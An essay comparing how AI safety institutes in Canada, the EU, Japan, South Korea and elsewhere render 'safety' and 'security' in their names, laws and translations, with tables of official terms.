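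When the US institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it took the abbreviation CAISI, which the Canadians had already been using for seven months. For more than a year, "CAISI" could mean either of two North American government bodies that test AI models. An entry in the OECD's policy catalogue from July 2026, *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), adds the country to the abbreviation, presumably for this reason. The Americans have since added a second S to theirs. The Canadian institute's French abbreviation, ICSIA, was never ambiguous, because nobody else uses it.

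### The minister's other name for it

In the English press release, Champagne mistakenly calls the institute "The Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security" when he says it will put Canada at the forefront of efforts to use AI responsibly. The rest of the release uses the official name, which has "Safety" instead of "Security".

In the French release, the same quotation begins with the institute's correct French name. The odd English version follows the French word order and has "Security" where the French has *sécurité*. Most likely someone wrote the quotation in French, and a translator who did not recognise the official name translated it word for word. Champagne comes from Québec, so a French original would not be surprising.

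This happened three months before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, so it cannot have been an imitation. It was an accident, and nobody seems to have objected. An institute for *sécurité* can become one for "Security" in English without anyone intending to change its subject. Some of the English labels for France's INESIA probably arose the same way.

The adjectives in the two releases match less consistently than the nouns, with English "safe" appearing in French sometimes as *sûr* and sometimes as *sécuritaire*. Champagne promises AI that is "safe, responsible, and trustworthy", which in French is *sûre, responsable et digne de confiance*. The head of the National Research Council is quoted on the "safe and reliable development" of AI systems, which in French is their *mise au point sécuritaire et fiable*. In France, *sécuritaire* usually describes law-and-order politics, so a Parisian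 might find the phrase strange, but in Canada the word is an ordinary one for "safe". Because this common adjective is related to *sécurité*, it is easier to use *sécurité* for "safety" in Canadian French than in France.

### If "Safety" became "Security"

If the Canadian government followed Britain and replaced "Safety" with "Security", the institute's English name would become the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Security Institute, still abbreviated CAISI. Its French name, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, could stay the same because *sécurité* also translates "security". The French abbreviation, ICSIA, and the e-mail address would not change either.

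The minister would then have to announce a new English name for the institute while its French name stayed the same. The French press release would have to quote the English names to explain the change.

The government could instead also change the French name, replacing *sécurité* with *sûreté*. The acronym ICSIA would stay the same, since both nouns begin with S. But *sûreté* has no consistent meaning in Canadian government names, as the official titles of five federal bodies show.

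| English name | French name | English word and its French match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public Safety Canada | Sécurité publique Canada | Safety, *sécurité* |
| Transportation Safety Board of Canada | Bureau de la sécurité des transports du Canada | Safety, *sécurité* |
| Canadian Security Intelligence Service | Service canadien du renseignement de sécurité | Security, *sécurité* |
| Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Commission canadienne de sûreté nucléaire | Safety, *sûreté* |
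| Canadian Air Transport Security Authority | Administration canadienne de la sûreté du transport aérien | Security, *sûreté* |

In Canadian government usage, *sûreté* and *sécurité* can each mean either "safety" or "security". One name follows the usage of nuclear engineers and another that of airport staff, much as in France. In Québec, *sûreté* also suggests the police, because the provincial force is the Sûreté du Québec, so an institute for the *sûreté* of AI might sound like a police unit there.

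So *sécurité* would not have to change, and there would be good reasons to keep it. This does not explain why the government kept "Safety" in English. A Canadian minister who wanted to make Kyle's point to English speakers could have changed that one word and kept the French name as it was.

### One French noun for three English labels

The Canadian government has begun to use "security" more in English, though not in the institute's name. On 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada issued a statement titled *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The original agreement, from May 2024, was called the "UK-Canada Science of AI Safety Partnership". The statement commits the "Canadian AI Safety Institute" and the "UK AI Security Institute" to further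 cooperation, and the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) uses the same two names.

The partnership's content has shifted in the same direction as its label. The two governments plan to work on common standards for AI security and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They also agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, though these would have fitted the old label equally well.

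Ottawa has not given up the word "safety". The same statement mentions a meeting that Solomon had held on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on "AI safety". Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* that the minister was still talking about Canada's advocacy in those terms a few days after the meeting. "Security" in the partnership's title may be the British partner's word.

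The English distinction between "safety" and "security" is not visible in French. The French title of the October statement uses *sécurité*, and so does the headline of a French-language agency report on Solomon's September remarks, Le Journal de Joliette's *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), where Karadeglija's English headline has "safety".

A third English label appeared in November, when France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration in Paris with AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, and several civil society groups. The Canadian government published it in English as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The French president's website also uses "safety and security" in the English title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée,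 2026), but the French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), uses only *sécurité*.

The signatories meant both safety and security. They undertook to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and to the loss of human control. The first sentence of the French text also separates the two ideas that its title combines, with *sûre, sécurisée* corresponding to "safe, secure". These adjectives work as a pair as long as *sécurisée* can mean "secured against attack". The title needed a noun, and the French drafters evidently thought one was enough.

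Within two years, Canadian officials signed documents whose English titles used "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI safety and security", while the French title used *sécurité* each time. An analyst who counted the English terms to measure a change in policy would find a trend that does not appear in the French versions.

### The EU's "Safety and Security" chapter

The EU belongs to the international network through the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office evaluates general-purpose models, as Wählisch notes, and can also enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The office's name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but both words appear in the title of a chapter in a document that companies use to comply with the act.

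Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in English, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and "Safety and Security". Even in English, people often shorten "safety and security" to "safety". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's web page, lists the subjects as "safety, transparency and copyright". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, likewise refers to "safety obligations" before discussing the Safety and Security chapter.

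In the chapter, "safety mitigations" are measures that stop a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. "Security mitigations" protect the model itself from theft and unauthorised access. The distinction depends on whether the model is the source or the target of harm, not on anyone's intention. If a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the refusal is therefore a safety measure under the Code. Kyle saw the same risk as a reason to put "Security" in the British institute's name.

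Much of the safety work in this chapter of the Code is aimed at malicious users. Translators who do not know this could easily translate "safety" with a word for protection from accidents, which would be too narrow.

A translator also cannot drop one of the nouns, because the chapter contains a separate commitment for each. EU terminology lists are little help, since most of them cover only one of the two ideas. The EU's agency for safety at work gives equivalents in 25 languages for "safety systems" (EU-OSHA's *Safety systems*). The German is *Sicherheitssystem*, the Italian *sistemi di sicurezza*, the Swedish *säkerhetssystem* and the Polish *systemy bezpieczeństwa*. In all four, the word for safety can also mean security.

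EU translators dealt with the same problem in a 2004 regulation on ship and port security, where they needed a term for "security" that sailors would not confuse with safety at sea. The next table shows the title of the Code's chapter using their terms. Both the word-for-word titles and the shipping-style ones are unofficial illustrations of what each language allows.

| Language | "Safety and Security" word for word | With the shipping term for "security" | Literal back-translation of the shipping version |
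| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | *Sicherheit und Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit und Gefahrenabwehr* | Safety/security and the averting of danger |
| French | *sécurité et sécurité* | *sécurité et sûreté* | Safety/security and security (in the shipping sense) |
| Spanish | *seguridad y seguridad* | *seguridad y protección* | Safety/security and protection |
| Italian | *sicurezza e sicurezza* | *sicurezza e sicurezza* | Safety/security and safety/security |
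| Swedish | *säkerhet och säkerhet* | *säkerhet och skydd* | Safety/security and protection |
| Polish | *bezpieczeństwo i bezpieczeństwo* | *bezpieczeństwo i ochrona* | Safety/security and protection |

The Spanish, Swedish and Polish versions suit the Code well. The Code's security commitment is about protecting AI, so *protección* works there, although it would mislead in the British institute's name. German *Gefahrenabwehr* fits less well, because German officials also use it for protection from fires and floods. The Italian translators of the shipping regulation kept *sicurezza* and relied on context to make the meaning clear, but this does not work in a title with both nouns. Italian specialists often use the English words *safety* and *security*.

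French has two nouns, but their order varies by field. Enssib, a French school for librarians, describes the chapter in its online catalogue as the one on "la sûreté et la sécurité". This order matches computer scientists' usage but reverses the one used in shipping, so a port official reading the title could match each noun to the wrong half of the chapter.

Some EU languages make it easier to distinguish safety from security. In Estonian, the agency translates "safety systems" as *ohutussüsteemid*, from *ohutus*, literally "absence of danger", and the language has other nouns for security. Dutch has *veiligheid* for safety and *beveiliging* for the act of securing something, though the agency lists compounds of both as equivalents of "safety systems". Romanian sources differ even on the word for "safety". The agency's entry uses *securitatea*, whereas GEMET, an EU environmental thesaurus,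 translates "safety measure" as *măsură de siguranță*.

A poor translation of the chapter's title would confuse readers but would not change anyone's legal duties, which come from the AI Act. The Code is voluntary in every language. The Commission and the AI Board, a committee of member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for companies to show compliance with the Act.

### The AI Act in equal versions

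The AI Act is different because every official language version has full legal force, even though negotiators worked mainly in English. When versions seem to differ, the EU's Court of Justice compares them and considers the purpose of the rule. A company in Munich can therefore rely on the German text, but it cannot assume that a court will consider only that version.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act mentions both safety and security. It defines the "systemic risk" of general-purpose models partly by their possible effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

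| Language | The words for "safety, public security" | Literal back-translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | *die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit* | Safety/security, public safety/security |
| Spanish | *la seguridad, la seguridad pública* | Safety/security, public safety/security |
| French | *la sûreté, la sécurité publique* | Safety (here), public security |

The German and Spanish texts repeat the noun, adding an adjective the second time. Someone who reads only the German list could wonder why the legislators mentioned *öffentliche Sicherheit* at all, since *Sicherheit* seems to include it already. The English version shows that they meant two different things. Because all the versions have equal legal force, a court could use the English or French text to clarify the German one.

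The French translators used *sûreté* for "safety" in Article 3 but not in the rest of the Act. Article 1, which sets out the law's aims, lists *la santé*, *la sécurité* and fundamental rights as things to protect, with *sécurité* for "safety". The translators probably chose *sûreté* in Article 3 to avoid using *sécurité* twice in a row, since *sécurité publique* is the fixed French term for "public security" in the EU treaties. The English text has no corresponding difference in meaning between "safety" in Article 1 and "safety" in Article 3.

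The German version has no such variation. In the text that the Council of the European Union prepared for adoption, the first recital provides for a high level of protection for *Gesundheit* (health) and *Sicherheit*, the noun also used in the definition of systemic risk. That text had no legal force of its own. The authoritative version is the one the European Union (2024) published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

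The Act generally uses a narrower term for protection from attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have a suitable level of "cybersecurity", which is *Cybersicherheit* in German, *ciberseguridad* in Spanish, *cybersäkerhet* in Swedish and *cyberbezpieczeństwo* in Polish. In these languages the noun alone can mean either safety or security, and the prefix shows that security is meant. This works because Article 15 deals with attacks on computer systems, but the prefix would not help with biological weapons or fraud.

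The Act runs to 144 pages in the French printing, which leaves plenty of room for such additions. A name has little room for them, but an institute's founders can choose one that avoids the problem, as the Commission did with the AI Office.

### English-speaking countries that kept "Safety"

The main French noun for safety also means security, which may explain why Canada's French name has not changed. It does not explain why the English name is also unchanged, and officials who work in English have kept or chosen "Safety" elsewhere too.

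| Country | English name | When the government announced the institute | Timing relative to the British renaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nine months before |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Three months before |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 30 January 2025 | Two weeks before |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 25 November 2025 | Nine months after |

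Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The British institute still listed it as the Singapore AI Safety Institute in the summer of 2026, after both of the 2025 renamings. Singapore has four official languages, but its civil servants work in English and could have adopted "Security" without needing a translation.

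India announced its institute a day before France announced INESIA. Most of the work of setting it up came later, when officials already knew about the British change, but they kept "Safety". Hindi, the other official language of India's central government, has *suraksha* for both safety and security. This probably did not affect the choice, since the institute's name is in English and built on IndiaAI, the brand of the government's AI programme.

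Australia is the best test because its government chose a name after both renamings. It signed the Seoul statement on such institutes in May 2024 and was a founding member of the network, but it had no institute of its own until ministers announced one in November 2025. By then the British had switched to "Security" and the Americans to a name with neither word. Australia still chose "Safety", and did so in English, the language in which Kyle had drawn his contrast.

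Australia's choice of "safety" has several possible explanations. "AI safety" was the name of the research field, and the network still had "Safety Institutes" in its title until the following month. Australians are also used to seeing "safety" in government names for work that includes deliberate harm, such as the eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online abuse. Or ministers may have wanted to show that they took a wider view of AI's dangers than London or Washington did. English has both "safety" and "security", so its vocabulary doesn't show which explanation is right.

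The continued use of "AI safety institute" as a general label is weaker evidence, because the label comes from the names of the first institutes and can stay in use after institutes are renamed. In September 2026, Wählisch applied it to a group that included Australia, India and Singapore, but also Britain and the United States, whose institutes no longer had "Safety" in their names.

Of the six governments that named an institute in English for an English-speaking public, only the British and American ones dropped "Safety". Since the other four kept it, language isn't needed to explain why an English name stayed the same elsewhere, even where the officials who kept it work in Japanese or Korean. Language could still have played a part in those countries by making the British change harder to notice or less interesting to copy. Showing that it did would require evidence from the people who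 chose the names, such as a minister's account of rejecting "Security" because the name in the country's own language would have stayed the same.

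## Japan: a borrowed English word instead of anzen

Japan's AI safety institute uses its English name at home, written in Japanese script as AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (roughly *ē-ai sēfuti insutityūto*). The Japanese government could have followed the British renaming of February 2025 just by replacing one English loanword, *sēfuti*, with another, *sekyuriti*, which Japanese speakers use every day. Readers would have seen the change in both languages, and the abbreviation AISI could have stayed. The government has instead kept "Safety" in both names and given the institute more security work.

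### *Anzen* and its relatives

*Anzen* is the everyday Japanese word for safety. It uses the same two characters as the Chinese word *anquan*, but Japanese has more words than Chinese for safety from enemies or thieves.

| Word | In Japanese script | Usual meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *anzen* | 安全 | Safety | *kōtsū anzen*, road safety |
| *anzensei* | 安全性 | The property of being safe | *AI anzensei*, "AI safety" |
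| *anzen anshin* | 安全・安心 | Safety and peace of mind | A common phrase in government strategies |
| *anzen hoshō* | 安全保障 | National or international security | *Kokka Anzen Hoshō Kyoku*, the National Security Secretariat |
| *hoan* | 保安 | Keeping a place or an installation safe and orderly | *hoan kensa*, the security check at an airport |
| *sēfuti* | セーフティ | Safety, in borrowed terms | *sēfuti netto*, a safety net |
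| *sekyuriti* | セキュリティ | Mostly information security | *saibā sekyuriti*, cybersecurity |

Engineers measure *anzensei* when they test the safety of a brake or a drug, and officials use *AI anzensei* as the native equivalent of "AI safety". A lift can be *anzen* while a nervous passenger has no *anshin*, or peace of mind, and the phrase *anzen anshin* covers both. The phrase also affects how translators treat "secure". The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 as chair of the G7, aims for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and its Japanese version uses *anshin* for "secure". *Anshin* is much closer in meaning to the Latin *securus*, "free from care", than to protection against hackers.

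*Anzen hoshō*, the Japanese term for security in "national security", literally means a guarantee of safety. A Japanese official therefore cannot write "national security" without writing *anzen*, the word for safety, although nobody confuses the two. The term also appears in the Japanese name of the United Nations Security Council. It is not limited to protection from enemies, since *shokuryō anzen hoshō* means food security.

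*Sekyuriti* mostly concerns computers, but it can also refer to a building's guards and alarms. Nuclear specialists use *kaku sekyuriti* for protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and *genshiryoku anzen* for preventing accidents. So Japanese can clearly distinguish safety from security when a field needs the distinction. It can also use two different terms where English could use "security" for both. In slides on AI policy from July 2025, published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025), AI is described as important for *anzen hoshō*, while the AI safety institute is to do research and develop tools for *AI sekyuriti*.

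### Founded "like the United States and Britain"

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the institute in December 2023, a month after the summit at Bletchley Park. It opened on 14 February 2024, exactly a year before Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name. It was the world's third such institute, after the British and American ones.

Japanese officials do not appear to have explained why they took the English words. They came closest in slides for a March 2024 meeting, where Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) wrote that the country had set up an institute "like the United States and Britain" in view of growing international interest in the *anzensei* of AI. This explains why Japan wanted the institute and suggests that its founders took the name along with the model. It also shows that officials had a Japanese word for the subject and used it.

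"Institute" may have been harder to translate than "Safety". The usual Japanese word, *kenkyūjo*, means a research institute. AISI Japan's mid-2024 introduction, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, states that the institute does not carry out its own research and development, so a name ending in *kenkyūjo* would have been slightly misleading. But the founders could have used *kikan*, a general word for an organisation, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

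The borrowed name has a practical drawback, because Japanese writers spell English sounds in more than one way. In the talk *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, the institute's director, Akiko Murakami (2024), used *AI anzensei* for the subject and left the institute's name in Roman letters. The next summer, in *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*, Murakami (2025) put the name into Japanese script but departed from the official spelling by lengthening the last vowel of *sēfuti* and leaving out the dot between the words.

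The abbreviation is more stable. Kenji Hiramoto (2024), the deputy director, explained in a July talk, *AI 規制について*, that people in Japan read it as a word, *eishī*. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, gives the official English name as "Japan AI Safety Institute", or J-AISI. The institute also signs itself "AISI Japan".

### What other people call it

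Journalists and officials have several ways to avoid the long name. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Kanehiro Akinai, October 2026) reports on the first technical workshop between the Japanese institute and its South Korean counterpart. The headline calls both of them *AI anzen kikan*, "AI safety organisations", and the article then gives the full borrowed name. The native label saves space in a headline because it has four characters after "AI", while the official name has fourteen and a dot.

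Officials often use the abbreviation as a common noun. In an August 2025 overview of the international network, AISI Japan (2025) described the EU's AI Office and France's INESIA as bodies "equivalent to an AISI". *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the institute's annual report of 31 March 2026, uses a more explicit label, referring to each country's organisation for "AI *anzensei*/*sekyuriti*", which covers the Japanese and British names without translating either.

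*AI anzen kikan* is the plainest of these labels, and nothing suggests that readers misunderstand it. The founders could therefore have given the institute a native name, and their choice of a borrowed one is not evidence that *anzen* was unsuitable.

### What the institute means by "AI *sēfuti*"

A loanword can acquire a technical meaning that the native word lacks, and the institute has given *sēfuti* one. In the annual report, AISI Japan defines "AI *sēfuti*" as a state in which, from a human-centred point of view, people maintain several qualities of an AI system:

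- *anzensei* and fairness, to reduce the social risks of using AI, including physical, psychological and economic ones
- privacy, to prevent the improper use of personal information
- *sekyuriti*, to deal with weaknesses in the system and attacks from outside
- transparency, so that people can check the system and receive suitable information about it

By definition, AI safety therefore includes both security and *anzensei*, which English speakers would also translate as "safety". *Sēfuti* is the wider word here and *anzensei* is one of its components, so a translator who uses "AI safety" for both loses a distinction that exists only in Japanese. The definition also includes fairness, which the British government removed from its institute's work when it changed the name.

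The institute's main practical document is a guide to evaluating AI systems, updated in July 2026 as *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第 1.20 版）* (2026). It is for companies that develop or supply AI and covers which risks to examine, who should examine them and when. The guide's summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), describes growing concern about "so-called AI *sēfuti*" and gives *akuyō*, *goyō* and inaccurate output as examples. *Akuyō* is use for a bad purpose and *goyō* is use by mistake. English "misuse" can mean either, so Japanese marks intention more clearly here. The institute includes both under AI *sēfuti*.

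Other officials do not follow the definition closely. On 7 April 2026, a week after the date of the annual report, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute should be able to assess AI "not only for *sēfuti* but also for *sekyuriti*". That wording makes sense if the two words name separate things, as they do in English engineering, but not if one includes the other. The economy ministry's January 2026 plan for new tests, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), also lists *anzensei* and *sekyuriti* as separate categories, and places bias, disinformation and information leaks under *anzensei*. An English-speaking engineer would probably put the leaks under security.

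The second word isn't settled either, as AISI Japan writes that the term *AI sekyuriti* has no consistent definition yet. The institute held four meetings between February 2025 and January 2026 to work out what it means, and eleven IT industry associations joined from the second one. The discussions have covered three tasks: making AI systems resistant to cyberattack, identifying new threats to social systems that contain AI, and assessing how vulnerable those systems are. The first meeting took place in the same month as the British renaming, but the tasks are much closer to computer security than to Kyle's wider list of threats.

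### The British renaming in Japanese

Japanese has at least four ways to translate "The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute", and all of them show the name change.

| Method | Old British name | New British name | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loanwords | *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto* | *AI Sekyuriti Insutityūto* | The new name suggests mainly computer security |
| National security term | *AI Anzen Kenkyūjo* | *AI Anzen Hoshō Kenkyūjo* | Ordinary crime seems out of place |
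| *Hoan* | *AI Anzen Kenkyūjo* | *AI Hoan Kenkyūjo* | The new name suggests inspectors at an airport or a gas plant |
| English names | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Readers need to know both English words |

With the national security term, 安全保障, AI安全研究所 becomes AI安全保障研究所. The new name keeps all the characters of the old one and adds two in the middle, so a reader might think that the institute had kept its subject and added a guarantee. The loanwords match the English names most closely in form. A full Japanese sentence using them would be *AIセーフティ・インスティテュートは現在、AIセキュリティ・インスティテュートである*.

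Japanese officials generally used the English names. In its August 2025 presentation, AISI Japan wrote "AI Security Institute" in Roman letters and added the Japanese for "renamed". It treated the new American name the same way. The Cabinet Office did the same in April 2026, but it also explained the changes in Japanese, so it had to choose which words to use.

According to that explanation, the British institute had shifted from *AI anzensei*, which includes the transparency, robustness and reliability of models, towards *sekyuriti*, which includes assessing whether someone could use AI for cyber or chemical attacks, or for crime. The Cabinet Office thus extends *sekyuriti* well beyond computers to match the British meaning. By contrast, it describes the American institute as moving towards competitiveness and *kokka anzen hoshō* (national security), with work on the AI systems of hostile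 countries.

An English summary would probably use "security" for both, but the Japanese wording suggests that Britain had turned to protection against attackers and criminals, and the United States to the interests of the state. This is partly true, since Britain gained a criminal misuse team and the American centre looks for backdoors in foreign models, but Kyle also justified the British change by national security. The officials may have written *sekyuriti* for Britain simply because the new English name contained "Security", and *kokka anzen hoshō* for the United States because the new American name had no such word to copy.

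The explanation also makes the British change sound larger than Kyle did when he said that the institute's work would stay the same. The Cabinet Office itself notes that in July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about 3 billion yen for research on keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Most researchers would call that AI safety, which supports Kyle's claim.

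Elsewhere in the same slides, the Cabinet Office uses the national security term for every country's work. It divides the world's "AI *anzen hoshō* strategies" into three types: a British and American one based on the government's own testing, a European one based on law, and one in Singapore, Canada and South Korea based on open tools and research communities. It says Japan should take the best of each. Three of these countries had "Safety" in the English names of their institutes, but the official evidently saw no problem with calling their work *anzen hoshō*.

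### Fewer mentions of the British summit

The institute describes itself in a set of slides, "About the AI Safety Institute (AISI)", which it updates every few months. The slides' title and the name they use for the institute are the same in every version from 2024 to July 2026, but the account of the institute's founding has changed.

| Version | Sentence on the founding | Bletchley summit in the timeline |
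| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 and January 2025 | None, only a list of dates | Yes |
| May and June 2025 | "After discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Summit" | Yes |
| August 2025 | The same sentence | No, only a footnote |
| July 2026 | "After discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process" | No, only a footnote |

The November 2024 and January 2025 versions of *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024) list the "AI *Sēfuti* Summit" hosted by Britain as one of the steps that led to the institute. The May and June 2025 versions still list it, several months after the British had dropped the word "safety". By August the institute had replaced it in the timeline with Japanese projects, such as a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. The July 2026 version also removes the summit from the main sentence, but a link to the British government's page on it remains at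 the foot of the slide.

The British renaming is a possible reason, but the timing does not fit well. In August 2025 the institute reported the new name in the same presentation, yet still credited the summit in its main sentence. The newer timeline gives more space to Japan's own diplomacy, which would be a sufficient motive even without the renaming. The government also had no policy of leaving the British out. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office wrote that the summit had prompted the founding of the British and American institutes, with Japan's following in February 2024. It called the event the "AI *Anzensei* Summit", so the government's two accounts also use different Japanese words for "Safety".

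Old names also remained in descriptions of foreign partners. Before the renamings, the institute listed cooperation with "the AI Safety Institutes of Britain and the United States" among its tasks. It had removed the two countries from that line by August 2025. In its April 2026 overview, the Cabinet Office still used the old wording, although it reported both new names later in the document.

AISI Japan has also kept the old label for the international network. Its annual report and July 2026 slides still call the group the "AISI international network", although the report notes the new English name, which contains neither "Safety" nor "Institutes". The short label is convenient in Japanese, where the new name would be very long in either loanwords or native terms.

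### Security officials from the beginning

The institute is small, but many parts of the government are involved in it. The Cabinet Office runs a conference of ministries that decides general policy. A committee under the institute's director plans the work, and a secretariat carries it out with five public research and technology bodies.

The National Security Secretariat, the National Police Agency and the defence ministry have been on the list of participants since the conference first met on 29 February 2024, according to the institute's introduction of that year. Their presence therefore owes nothing to the British renaming. There were ten participating ministries and agencies at first and AISI Japan counted twelve in 2026. The ministries that joined were those for health, agriculture, and land and transport, none of which deals mainly with security. (Three additions make only twelve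 because the newer list counts the National Security Secretariat and the cybersecurity office as one.)

The secretariat belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. Hiramoto told a seminar audience in 2024 that it was put there partly because IPA already had a security centre whose research included AI. Asked whether AI risks differ from ordinary computer risks, the deputy director said there was hardly any difference, though AI raises some technical problems of its own, such as generated images that might pass a face recognition check.

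Until recently the secretariat had six teams, including one for security. In July 2026 AISI Japan listed three groups instead, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and *anzen kenshō*, or safety verification. None of the groups has *sekyuriti* in its name, but one has *anzen*, the native word that the founders left out of the institute's name. The new groups have presumably taken over the security work, since the government was asking for more of it.

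### More staff and a wider mandate

Hiramoto said the institute had 25 or 26 people in July 2024. It had 31 in April 2026, some of whom also had other jobs, while Britain's had more than 200. In a review that April, the Cabinet Office said the Japanese institute could not build its own evaluation tools or test models as others did, and had mostly produced guides for companies. It also said the institute had not examined AI for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's beliefs, or backdoors, which the Cabinet Office considers matters of national security and cybersecurity. It attributed these gaps to a shortage of staff and money.

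This assessment shows how little one can learn from the names. The body with "Safety" in its name did hardly any national security work, even though security officials were among its overseers and its definition of safety included security.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already ordered the institute's expansion on 19 December 2025, but did not ask for a new name. Takaichi said that AI directly affects industrial competitiveness and *anzen hoshō*, the nation's security, and that people were becoming more anxious about its *anzensei*. Takaichi therefore told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain, and to take every precaution for *AI sekyuriti*, which the institute should provide. An English translator could use "security" for both *anzen hoshō* and *sekyuriti*, but would need "safety" for *anzensei*.

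The governing Liberal Democratic Party made a similar proposal the same day, using the British institute as its benchmark. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 had already set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, up from 380 million the year before. By April 2026 the government planned to have 60 staff within a year and 100 within three. It asked ministries to lend 13 officials, including three to work on *AI sekyuriti* and *anzen hoshō* and five to work on guidelines for the *anzensei* of AI in fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education. More of these posts were therefore still for what English speakers would call safety than for security.

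Like Britain's, the planned tests cover help with chemical and biological weapons, but they also cover deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute would also give technical support to government investigations of discrimination by AI in education and hiring. Japan was copying the British institute's size and access to unreleased models, but not its new name or narrower list of subjects.

According to the prime minister's office, Takaichi again promised in July 2026 to strengthen the institute and to revise Japan's 2025 AI law so that the government could evaluate powerful models. A draft outline followed on 18 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) that suppliers of the most capable AI would be legally required to take safety measures and report serious harm. Penalties would apply only to companies that ignored official orders or requests for reports. The law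 would also give the institute a larger role, but the outline does not specify how much larger.

The drafters use *anzen* to describe the suppliers' duty, which is to take measures to "ensure *anzen*" against risks from AI. The risks they have in mind are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and AI that behaves unexpectedly. The first two involve attackers, but the last need not. So in the document most likely to become law, the ordinary Japanese word covers both safety and security, much as *Sicherheit* would in German.

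The outline uses the institute's full borrowed name. If parliament writes that name into the law, changing it later to use *sekyuriti* might require an amendment. The loanwords should not keep the name out of the law, since Japan already has a Digital Agency, *Dejitaru-chō*, and a basic law on *saibā sekyuriti*.

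## South Korea: three words, and a name fixed in law

The Korean name of South Korea's AI safety institute uses *anjeon*, the everyday word for safety, which goes back to the same two Chinese characters as Japanese *anzen*. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, but Korean has two other common words for security, *boan* and *anbo*, which have different uses. The government could therefore have copied the British renaming of February 2025 in Korean, and readers would have noticed. It has kept *anjeon* in the Korean name and "Safety" in the English one, and a law containing the Korean name took effect in January 2026.

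### *Anjeon*, *boan* and *anbo*

| Word | In Korean script | Usual meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *anjeon* | 안전 | Safety | *Jungang Jaenan Anjeon Daechaek Bonbu*, the government's disaster and safety headquarters |
| *boan* | 보안 | Protective security, especially of information | *Geumyung Boanwon*, the Financial Security Institute, which protects banks' computer systems |
| *anbo* | 안보 | National security | *Gukga Anbosil*, the president's National Security Office |

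The disaster and safety headquarters had a typical *anjeon* problem in September 2025. Workers at a government data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries to the basement, away from the computers, when one sparked. The fire burned out a computer room and stopped all 709 government systems at the site. Full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026), a plan to repair how the state runs its computers. Nobody had attacked the centre. If hackers had stopped the same systems, Koreans would have called it a failure of *boan*.

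*Boan* is the usual word for security in computing, and *saibeo boan* means cybersecurity. Park (2026), in *오픈AI, 사이버 보안 접근권 '데이브레이크' 韓 기업 5개사 확대*, uses it to describe Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives partners access to its specialised cybersecurity models. In September OpenAI extended the programme from public bodies to five private companies. The public bodies included the Korea Internet & Security Agency, whose Korean name means "Korea Internet Promotion Agency" and contains no word for security.

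*Anbo* is *boan* with its two syllables reversed. It is short for *anjeon bojang*, "guarantee of safety", which corresponds to Japanese *anzen hoshō*. Formal names such as that of the National Security Council still use the long form, so the term for national security contains the word for safety, although few speakers would think of it.

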